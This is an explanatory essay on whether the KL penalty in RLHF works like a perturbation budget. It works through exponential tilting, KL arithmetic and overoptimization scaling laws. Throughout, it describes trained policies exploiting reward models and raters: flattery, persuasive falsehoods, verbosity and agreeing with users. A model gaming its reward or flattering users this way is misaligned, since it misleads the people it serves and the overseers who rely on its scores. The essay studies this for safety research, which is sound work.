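# Does the KL penalty in RLHF act as a perturbation budget?

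## What a perturbation budget is and what RLHF has in its place

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. Raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Because this rewards what raters approve of, it can also reward flattery and persuasive falsehood. Some researchers describe that danger in terms taken from computer vision, where a small change to a picture can make an image classifier fail. Vision researchers limit the size of the change in advance and call this limit a perturbation budget. RLHF sets no such limit on the answers that raters see. Instead, it usually penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from those of a fixed earlier model.

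### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong even though the right answer has not changed. In the standard illustration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) started with a photograph of a panda. For each pixel value, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record and too small for the eye to notice. After this change, GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "gibbon" instead of "panda", according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

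Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a general definition of an adversarial example in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, an altered input x′ is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. For images, D is usually a norm of the difference between the two pictures. With the max norm, which Goodfellow and colleagues used, ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. The inputs within this limit form the norm ball, a ball of radius ε around x, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls ε itself the "perturbation budget".

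A perturbation budget limits how much the input can change, but not how much the output changes as a result. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a linear model that has n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the output moves by ε·m·n. With a hundred thousand inputs, shifts of 0.007 that are each too small to see can together move the output by 700 times the average weight.

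Carlini and colleagues give several reasons for limiting how much an attacker can change an input. The most basic is that a large enough change can alter the correct answer. If an attacker could repaint a picture of a panda until it showed a gibbon, a classifier that output "gibbon" would be right. Researchers assume that changes smaller than ε leave the true class the same, so they count any change in the classifier's label within that limit as an error. Carlini and colleagues are willing to drop the limit when it isn't needed to preserve the true class. For example, someone disguising malware may rewrite as much of the file as they like, as long as the program still does its harm.

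The limit also caps the attacker's strength. An attacker with no restrictions could flip bits in the network's weights, and no defence against altered pictures would help. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) bases its training method on such a limit. It defines a set of permitted alterations for each data point, searches the set for the worst one, and trains the classifier on what the search finds.

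A stated limit also makes results comparable. Carlini and colleagues define the worst-case loss at budget ε by taking each input, finding the largest loss anywhere in its ball, and averaging those maxima over inputs. This number means little without its ε. According to figures collected in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, an image classifier defence called DensePure guarantees the right label on 77.8% of test images at one limit and on 54.6% at a limit three times as large. If the designers of a defence claim robustness within a certain distance in one norm, an attack that stays small only in a different norm may be informative, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as breaking the defence.

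### How RLHF trains a model

RLHF has three stages. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) applies them to LLaMA 7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to 10,000 instructions. In the second, raters compare model-written answers to another 10,000 instructions, and a reward model learns from their choices to give any answer a single score. In the third, reinforcement learning, the language model answers 20,000 further instructions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

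Nothing in this loop corresponds to the original photograph. The model does not start from a correct answer and alter it, and no rule tells it how far an answer may depart from anything. Left alone, the third stage tends to go wrong in a conspicuous way. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters among the symptoms. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and the quantity that training maximizes becomes

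J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward model's score. A policy is a model treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the reference policy, which stays fixed. The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x) over answers sampled from π, measured in nats. If π gives an answer probability 0.2 and π₀ gives it 0.02, that answer's log-ratio is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from r for each nat of KL divergence.

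The reference is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. Lambert and Sun and colleagues both describe this as the usual choice, and Lambert adds that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead. The raw pretrained model continues text of every kind found in its training data, while the fine-tuned model answers in the manner of its demonstrations, including whatever habits those contain. In Sun and colleagues' set-up, another language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote the demonstrations. Drift from the reference is therefore drift from an assistant that already has a style of dealing with users.

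### Exponential tilting

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. This is exponential tilting. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from 2026, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

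Substituting the formula for π* into the KL divergence of any policy π from π* gives KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r]/β + ln Z(x). Multiplying this by −β gives J(π) minus a constant, so J is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as a belief update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) contains the same identity for multi-step tasks, where a policy falls short of the best attainable value by β times its expected KL from the optimal policy, summed over the steps.

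If one answer to a prompt scores a point higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, that answer stays at zero however high its score. Any answer with nonzero probability under the reference keeps some probability, because the exponential is never zero. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) object to the penalty for this reason in *Mission Impossible*, a paper on prompts that coax models into harmful output. Harmful answers that the fine-tuned model can produce remain possible after RLHF, even if training pushes their probability close to zero.

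Real training only approximates π*. It takes a finite number of steps, estimates the KL from sampled answers, and uses a network that may not be able to represent the tilted distribution. The formula gives the objective's optimum, and a run can stop well short of it.

### Penalty and cap, token and episode

A budget, strictly speaking, is a cap, and a KL penalty does not set one. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) writes KL-regularized reinforcement learning both ways, as a constraint with a bound and as a soft penalty with a constant. With the constraint, training maximizes reward subject to KL ≤ K, so drift cannot exceed K whatever the rewards are. The penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount from the objective for each nat of KL, so the amount of drift depends on how much reward the policy can gain by drifting.

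If the reference model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, β is 1, and the reward model scores that kind one point above all others, the exact solution raises its share to 2.7%, with a KL of 0.01 nats. If the advantage is ten points, the same β gives a share of 99.6% and a KL of 4.6 nats. A KL cap of 0.01 nats would have limited the share to 2.7% in both cases. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so you can't infer much from β about how far the policy will move without knowing the scale of the rewards.

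The two forms share a family of solutions. When a cap binds, the best policy is again a tilted reference, with β set so that the KL is exactly K nats. Early practice combined the two forms. In his lecture, Lambert describes how the first RLHF work on language models chose a target KL and used a controller to raise β when the measured KL was above the target and lower it when it was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended at the same KL, which made them comparable, much as a common ε does for attacks on classifiers. Most developers later returned to a small fixed β, and some recent recipes have no KL term.

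Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the KL between the trained model and the reference can be measured at each token by comparing their probabilities for the next one. The KL of a whole response or conversation, called the episode KL, is the expected sum of these per-token KLs. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, and to 50 nats over ten such responses in one conversation. The total can also come almost entirely from one token. For example, if the model begins with "yes" where the reference would nearly always have begun with "no", the remaining tokens may add very little KL. Sun and colleagues apply the penalty at every token and add the reward model's score at the last one, so training balances the score against the KL summed over the response. A reported KL figure is ambiguous without its unit, because the per-token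 and per-response figures for the same run differ by a factor of the response's length.

### The analogy with an attack on a classifier

With these pieces in place the comparison between RLHF and an adversarial attack is easy to lay out.

| Part | Attack on an image classifier | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whoever alters the image | The reinforcement learning step |
| Victim | The classifier | The rater, or the reward model that predicts raters' choices |
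| Input | The image | The answer to a given prompt |
| Starting point | One correctly labelled image | The reference policy's distribution over answers |
| Limit | Distance from the original at most ε | A penalty or cap on KL from the reference |
| Success | A wrong label, though the true class is the same | An exploit: an answer that scores above its true quality |

FAR.AI's 2023 article makes most of this comparison. It describes alignment methods as a main system that learns with the assistance of helper systems, and it argues that helpers are vulnerable to attack, as image classifiers are. In RLHF the helper is the reward model, which supplies the training signal, so training partly rewards the main system for exploiting it. The article's table of risks, which it describes as subjective, rates the main system's incentive to exploit the helper as "high" for RLHF and "low" for plain imitation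 of demonstrations. The adversary need not be malicious and might be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent. The article also treats the people behind the reward model as possible victims, since the main system may learn to trick them.

In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe KL regularization to a trusted policy as a common countermeasure against undesired behaviour and argue that it can fail. In a LessWrong thread on the paper, one commenter remarked in passing, without proof, that its experiment resembles an attack on an image classifier, where an attacker can maximize almost any function while staying within a small distance of a true image. Here the function is a faulty reward model, and KL to a base model would have to serve as the distance limit. The commenter suggested a remedy from image research, which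 is to check that outputs look normal at several scales, both token by token and in summary. They suspected that low-KL exploits would look odd in summary, but said that someone would have to test this.

This analogy is easy to confuse with a related one in which the roles are reversed. When a user writes a prompt to coax harmful output from a language model, the user is the attacker and the model is the victim. Su and colleagues, who study this case, point out that any change to a prompt is perceptible, so invisibility can't justify ε as it does for images. They instead bound how far the attacker can shift the model's distribution over answers. This limit is closer to a KL ball than to a pixel budget.

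### Three differences between a norm ball and a KL ball

A norm ball is defined around a single input, such as a photograph. Given the photograph and an ε, anyone can check whether an altered copy is inside the ball, and copies outside it are forbidden. A KL ball is defined around a distribution of outputs, so one answer can't be checked this way. A single answer has a log-ratio, but the KL is a property of the whole policy. The trained model can still give any answer that has nonzero probability under the reference model, and the limit restricts only how often it does.

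A norm ball also limits every case, whereas KL is an average. Carlini and colleagues average their worst-case loss over images, but the limit applies to each image separately. With KL, the limit applies to the average. A mean of 1 nat per prompt permits 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the other ninety-nine, and an answer with a log-ratio of 100 is about 10⁴³ times as probable as it was under the reference. The same departure on one prompt in ten thousand would add only 0.01 nats to the average, which a developer watching the mean would hardly notice.

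A fixed β limits the KL on each prompt, not only the average. At the exact solution, the KL on a prompt cannot exceed the reward gained on that prompt divided by β, because otherwise the unchanged reference would score better on the penalized objective. A KL of 100 nats therefore requires at least 100β in extra reward, which is 2 points on the reward model's scale at the β of 0.02 that Sun and colleagues used. Whether 2 points is a large gain depends on how widely the scores spread. The prompts to worry about are those on which the reward model scores some answer far too high.

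Finally, a norm measures how far an input has moved, while KL measures how much more probable a model's outputs have become than they were under the reference model. Suppose that when asked whether a bridge design is sound, the reference says yes half the time and no half the time. A model that always says yes, in the same words as the reference's own yes answers, has a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although half of its replies now have the opposite meaning. Another model gives the reference's answers unchanged but opens each with a greeting that the reference uses once in a million replies. Its KL is 13.8 nats, for a change that no rater would mind. The most basic purpose of the pixel budget was to keep the right answer fixed while the input changed, but a small KL does not ensure that a model's answers keep their meaning.

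The KL penalty limits how much more probable outputs become, on average, than they were under one particular assistant, the reference policy. Some hold that RLHF needs no limit, since an exploit can be defined by its score and true quality alone. If a limit is needed, the question is whether this one restrains the exploitation of raters. That is most doubtful when the reference policy already flatters users and writes persuasive falsehoods, because doing more of either takes only a small rise in probability.

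## The view that the KL penalty works as a budget

On this view, the KL penalty restrains exploitation because raising an answer to a given frequency adds more KL the rarer that answer was under the reference policy. To keep an elaborate lie rare in the trained model, a developer would then need only a reference policy that seldom produces it and a small enough KL. Supporters can cite an interpretation of the penalty as Bayesian inference, a formula for how much KL a given change in behaviour requires, and experiments in which quality rises and then falls as KL grows.

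### Penalized training as a Bayesian update

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley set out the Bayesian reading in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They start with training that has no penalty, where the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time. They call this distribution collapse. The forum version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, reproduces samples from a language model trained with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other. One mention was enough for the full reward, and infinitely many sentences contain the word, but the model came to repeat "Paris" as often as it could.

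With the penalty, the optimum is the tilted reference policy, and the reference takes the role of a prior. The match with Bayes' rule is easiest to see when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose r(x, y) is the log of the probability that a rater accepts answer y, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, Z is the share of the reference's answers that raters accept, and the formula for π* becomes

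π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · Pr(accept | x, y) / Pr(accept | x)

The trained model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference model's answers that a rater accepts. A developer could get this distribution without training by sampling answers from the reference model and discarding those a rater rejects.

Under these conditions the protection against rare exploits is strong. An acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/Pr(accept | x). If raters accept one in five of the reference's answers to a prompt, that factor is 5. A false answer that the reference gives once in a million times, and that every rater believes, would rise to five in a million.

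The protection weakens as β falls. Dividing the reward by β raises the acceptance probability to the power 1/β, as if 1/β independent raters all had to accept the same answer. Suppose a deceptive kind of answer has a base rate of one in a million, and raters accept it with probability 0.95 and everything else with probability 0.8. At β = 1, training raises its frequency to 1.2 in a million. At β = 0.02, the value that Sun and colleagues used with their own reward scale, its frequency rises to about 0.5%, because the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities is raised to the 50th power.

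*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also notes that an answer with zero probability under the reference stays excluded. Language models in practice give every sequence some probability above zero, so strict exclusion hardly ever applies to them. But answers that are extremely unlikely under the reference are nearly excluded, which is why the penalty works so well against gibberish. For example, if the reference gives each token of a particular 500-token answer a probability of one in a hundred, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a policy that always gave this answer would have a KL of about 2,300 nats.

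Korbak and his co-authors also separate two ways for training to fail. A developer can choose the wrong target distribution, or choose the right one and approximate it badly. An exploit that raters like is a failure of the first kind. π* itself gives the exploit a raised probability, so better training brings the model closer to that probability. They concede that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which language models trained against them can exploit. In Bayesian terms, the reward is then false evidence, and the prior only limits how far it can move the posterior.

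Commenters on the forum version disagreed about how useful this limit is. One called staying close to the original distribution more of a hack, and would rather describe what people want more accurately and optimize that. The same commenter thought the penalty can still help by slowing the policy's change enough for the reward model to keep up, and might, more speculatively, protect a limited human overseer in the same way. Another replied that people may never learn to give good feedback on something as hard as telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data then guards against optimizing for bad feedback. That reply is closest to the budget view, and it holds only to the extent that the reference is more trustworthy than the feedback.

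### The KL cost of one behaviour

To find out what a given KL permits for one particular behaviour, such as inventing a source, group together all the answers that show it. Let p be the group's total probability under the reference, which is the base rate, and q its total probability under the trained model. The KL divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = d(q, p) + q · KL(inside the group) + (1 − q) · KL(outside the group)

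d(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The KL inside the group compares how the two models distribute probability among the answers that show the behaviour, and the KL outside it does the same for the other answers. Neither can be negative, so raising the behaviour's probability from p to q requires at least d(q, p) nats, however training achieves it. A policy reaches this minimum by multiplying the probability of every answer in the group by one factor and that of every other answer by another. Exponential tilting does this when the reward model gives all other answers the same score and every answer in the group that score plus a fixed bonus.

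The formula also holds for averages over prompts. Training changes the answers but not the prompts, so p and q can be frequencies over all prompts, and the mean KL per prompt must still be at least d(q, p). If the behaviour happens over a whole conversation, the limit applies to the episode KL.

The table gives the highest frequency a behaviour can reach under each of three KL caps, and the KL of a policy that always shows the behaviour.

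| Base rate | Cap of 0.1 nats | Cap of 1 nat | Cap of 10 nats | KL if always shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 13.8 nats |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 20.7 nats |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% | 27.6 nats |

These figures are upper limits. A policy reaches them only if all of its KL comes from making this one behaviour more likely, and none from making answers clearer or more helpful, which most of the reward is supposed to encourage. With a fixed β, the reward model must also score the behaviour far enough above everything else. If the base rate is one in a million, the behaviour needs a margin of 9.4β to reach 1.2%, 11.6β to reach 9.5% and 15β to reach 76%. With β at 1, an exploit that outscores everything else by three points goes from one in a million to about twenty in a million.

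Under a cap of 1 nat, the table shows that making an exploit a million times rarer in the reference only lowers the rate it can reach from 9.5% to 4.3%. The difference is small because the KL needed to reach a given rate depends on the logarithm of the base rate. The cap therefore keeps a rare exploit to a minority of answers, but the exploit can still become more common than it was in the reference. An exploit that is already common in the reference takes much less KL to amplify, and critics of the view start from that case.

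### Gold reward rises and then falls

The formula concerns one behaviour at a time, but developers more often want to know how far a policy can move before its answers get worse overall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to predict the gold model's choices, and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy rewards.

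Gao and his co-authors then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and had already been fine-tuned with supervised learning on human demonstrations. They optimized it either with reinforcement learning, in nearly all runs without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n, which draws n answers from the unchanged reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL of best-of-n from the reference is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

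In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes stirring up debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The reference model could already produce the tornado answer, and the larger search selected it because the proxy overrated it.

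Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With u for the square root of the KL, gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R = u(a − b·u)

reinforcement learning: R = u(a − b·ln u)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it, and R is zero for the unchanged reference. Gold reward rises steeply, slows, peaks and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. The stage after the peak is called overoptimization. The first curve peaks at u = a/(2b) and returns to the reference's score at u = a/b, where the KL is four times as large as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the KL at the return point is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. The second formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated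 worse.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose the formula for its best-of-n curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance. These regularities are the best experimental support for the budget view. For a given method and reward model, gold reward starts to fall at a predictable KL, and a developer could stop before that point.

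The same rise and fall in quality appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimization and two related methods, which train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose with KL and then fell under all three methods, except that the largest model showed little or no decline under identity preference optimization. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with win rates in place of gold reward.

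### How much KL the comparison data can support

Gao's group found no simple rule linking the shape of the curve to the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model. The model has a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction ρ of the responses are relevant. The reference policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy uses the results of M comparisons and may move at most K nats from the reference on average.

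The first part of their proof limits the gain by K alone. It uses a standard inequality which holds for any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + ln E_Q[exp(f)]

Let P be the trained policy, Q the reference, and f the reward above μ multiplied by a positive number t. Under the reference the reward is normal, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

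This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). True reward can therefore rise by at most 1.4σ for 1 nat of KL, 2σ for 2 nats and 4σ for 8 nats. Doubling this maximum takes four times the KL, which explains the square root in Gao's curves. If f instead equals t for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for all others, the same inequality with the best t gives d(q, p) again.

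The inequality also applies to the reward model's error, and this matters more for the budget view than the gain in true reward. Suppose the error, proxy minus gold, is roughly normal with standard deviation s on the reference's answers to a prompt. Then a policy within K nats of the reference on that prompt can raise the average error by at most s√(2K). Training can still exploit the reward model, but K limits in advance how much. The argument fails for the heavy-tailed errors that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines, because the last term of the inequality is then infinite.

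In the second part of the proof, Aouad and his co-authors limit the gain by the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one yields μ on average, and the most it can gain is the expected advantage of the best relevant response among those compared. This is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2ρM)). Together the two parts give

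gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2ρM)})

They also construct datasets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when K and M are large. The result is the law they write as √min(log M, K).

The law suggests setting the KL budget K near ln(ρM). A budget well below that level gives up possible improvement. Above it, the comparisons provide no further information about which answers are good, so extra KL can raise the proxy reward but not the ceiling on true reward. If every response is relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 12.6 nats. If one in a thousand is relevant, they support about 5.7. More data raises the ceiling slowly, by less than 50% when going from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

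A budget of that size does little to keep rare exploits rare. If a behaviour has a base rate of one in a million, a policy that used 12.6 nats on it could show it in about 93% of its answers, and 5.7 nats would be enough for 46%. The advice concerns how long the data can keep improving the average answer. To hold a one-in-a-million exploit to about 1% of answers, a developer would have to cap KL near 0.1 nats, far below what the data would support.

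Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 user prompts from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, drew 600 answers to each from a fixed reference model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and paired the answers to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that any n achieved. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks as M grew from 600 to 300,000. A curve in √M accounted for 80.3% and a straight line in M for 57.1%.

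The pattern held when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which they simulated by reweighting the 8,192 answers. It also held when they made the gold model's choices random enough to reverse about a third of the labels, although the fits were looser, at 95% to 96%. The experiment distinguishes √log M from log M less clearly. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The square root fitted statistically significantly better only with the larger proxies and noiseless labels.

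This experiment does not directly test the advice on K. A developer choosing a cap needs to know the KL at which the peak occurs, but the fits concern only the peak's height. The theory also assumes normally distributed gold rewards, whereas the distributions on the four prompts that Aouad's group examined were all skewed towards low scores. Neither optimization method involved training a language model with reinforcement learning, and the group lists policy training and human preferences among the things still to test.

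### What the same experiments show against the view

In one set of runs, Gao and his co-authors varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL. But the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping the training early. The penalty also let the policy collect more proxy reward at the same KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other runs, but cautioned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

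The theory of tilting helps to explain this. The tilted reference has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL, and the penalty pulls training towards it, but this result doesn't concern gold reward. A supporter of the budget view can accept the finding, because it makes the KL that a run reaches the quantity to control, whether by a penalty or by stopping training. But they must give up the idea that the penalty directs the policy towards real improvements at the same distance. One forum commenter had made a related point about Korbak's paper, arguing that if a developer tunes the training algorithm well, its built-in limit on the size of each update can replace the KL penalty entirely, at least while optimization stays light.

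Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while the KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. The KL at which gold reward peaks for one method therefore doesn't predict where it peaks for another. When Gao and his co-authors plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, but reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

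Two policies with the same KL can produce a rare behaviour at very different rates. A behaviour with a base rate of one in a million appears among 1,000 draws at most 0.1% of the time, and best-of-n can only choose an answer it has drawn. Best-of-1,000, which has a KL of 5.9 nats, can therefore show that behaviour in at most 0.1% of its answers, while another policy with the same KL could show it in 48%. This limit comes from how best-of-n searches, and a developer who looked only at the KL would not see it.

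Gao et al. argue that KL is a poor common measure because some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward. They also warn that a very small, well-targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. They don't test this warning experimentally, but it agrees with the formula for d(q, p), which shows that 0.1 nats is enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to more than one in a hundred.

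A small KL budget may also lead to cruder exploits. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of an answer alone predicted how much training had changed its probability. Length was a better predictor at smaller KL budgets, for every model size, and it was a better predictor in the smallest model than in the larger ones. They hypothesize that a policy that can change only a little relies on the simplest feature that earns reward. Verbosity is a mild exploit, but by the same reasoning a small budget might also fail to prevent a simple habit such as agreeing with the user.

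### The gold reward is a model

All of these experiments use a model as the standard of truth. Gao and Aouad used large reward models, and Rafailov used GPT-4. Where a curve declines, the policy's proxy score no longer tracks that model's judgement. If the proxy and the gold model share a bias, an answer that exploits it raises both scores and is recorded as an improvement.

Gao and his co-authors name this as the main limitation of their work. They measured the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but their set-up can't capture the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. As an example of the latter, they cite raters who choose options that only appear to match their intent, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the measured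 trends may not hold for models that can.

The sponge riddle is a small example. After 30,000 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge", so the experiment counted a wrong answer as an improvement on the right one. Similarly, a gold model trained on human raters' choices would reward flattery that they reliably prefer, and that flattery would count as a gain when the KL cap is set at the peak of gold reward.

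## The view that the KL penalty does not restrain common exploits

KL divergence compares the probabilities two models give each answer, regardless of whether the answer is true or manipulative. An exploit therefore adds KL only to the extent that training makes it more common than it was in the reference policy, and an exploit the reference already produces often has little room to increase. Raising a behaviour's rate to 100% takes 13.8 nats if the reference shows it in one answer in a million, but only 1.2 nats if the reference shows it in 30% of answers.

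People who hold this view can accept the arithmetic of the budget view, but they doubt that the exploits that matter most are rare. Assistants may already flatter users, go along with their mistakes and confidently state falsehoods before any reinforcement learning.

### Flattery at a base rate of 30%

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The reference policy praises the plan in 30% of its answers and criticizes it in 70%, and the reward model scores praise 2β higher than criticism. Exponential tilting multiplies the odds of praise by e², or about 7.4, which raises them from 0.43 to 3.2. Praise then makes up 76% of answers. By the formula for d(q, p), the KL divergence of this shift is 0.45 nats.

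A cap on the KL does no better than a penalty. A policy within 1 nat of the reference could praise the plan in 96% of its answers. If flattering answers always outscore critical ones, best-of-4 sampling reaches 76% without any training, because the chance that none of the four draws is flattering is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Its KL is at most 0.64 nats, by a bound proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Up to 0.19 of those nats come from picking the best-scoring answers among the flattering ones and among the critical ones, which doesn't change how often the policy flatters.

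The same reward advantage raises the rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour only to about seven in a million. The table shows the results for base rates in between.

| Base rate | Share after a 2β advantage | KL of that change | Highest share, 0.1-nat cap | Highest share, 1-nat cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.08 nats | 8% | 36% |
| 10% | 45% | 0.41 nats | 26% | 69% |
| 30% | 76% | 0.45 nats | 51% | 96% |
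| 50% | 88% | 0.33 nats | 72% | 100% |

A KL cap of 0.1 nats holds an exploit that appears in one in a million of the reference model's answers to about 1%, but it still allows flattery to rise from 30% to 51%. Raising flattery from 30% to 35% takes 0.006 nats, while raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to 5% takes 0.49 nats, about 85 times as much. For small changes, the KL is roughly the square of the change divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's rate in the reference model, so a given change takes the least KL when p is about half.

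These figures are for a whole answer, and the opening words may account for nearly all of the KL. Averaged over 300 tokens, 0.45 nats is 0.0015 nats per token, which would be hard to notice on a training dashboard. In a ten-turn conversation, the total depends on whether flattery in one of the reference's turns is related to flattery in the others. If the turns are independent, raising the rate of flattery from 30% to 76% in all ten takes 4.5 nats. If 30% of the reference's conversations are flattering throughout and the rest never are, the same increase takes 0.45 nats for the whole conversation.

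Training also finds common exploits more easily, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy samples. A policy that gave flattering answers to 30% of Sun and colleagues' 20,000 training instructions would produce about 6,000 of them in one pass, while a one-in-a-million behaviour would most likely not appear.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, notes that when the reference makes two outputs equally probable, the reward difference alone determines which becomes more common. If the reference gives a false answer as often as the true one, the false answer therefore becomes more common than the true one whenever the reward model scores it higher.

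### A larger penalty holds back everything

A developer who notices the flattery can raise β, but it has to be about nine times as large to stop praise of the business plan at 35%. The larger β also applies to every other behaviour. If a useful habit, such as checking the user's figures, starts at 30% and has the same reward advantage as flattery, it will also stop at 35% instead of reaching 76%.

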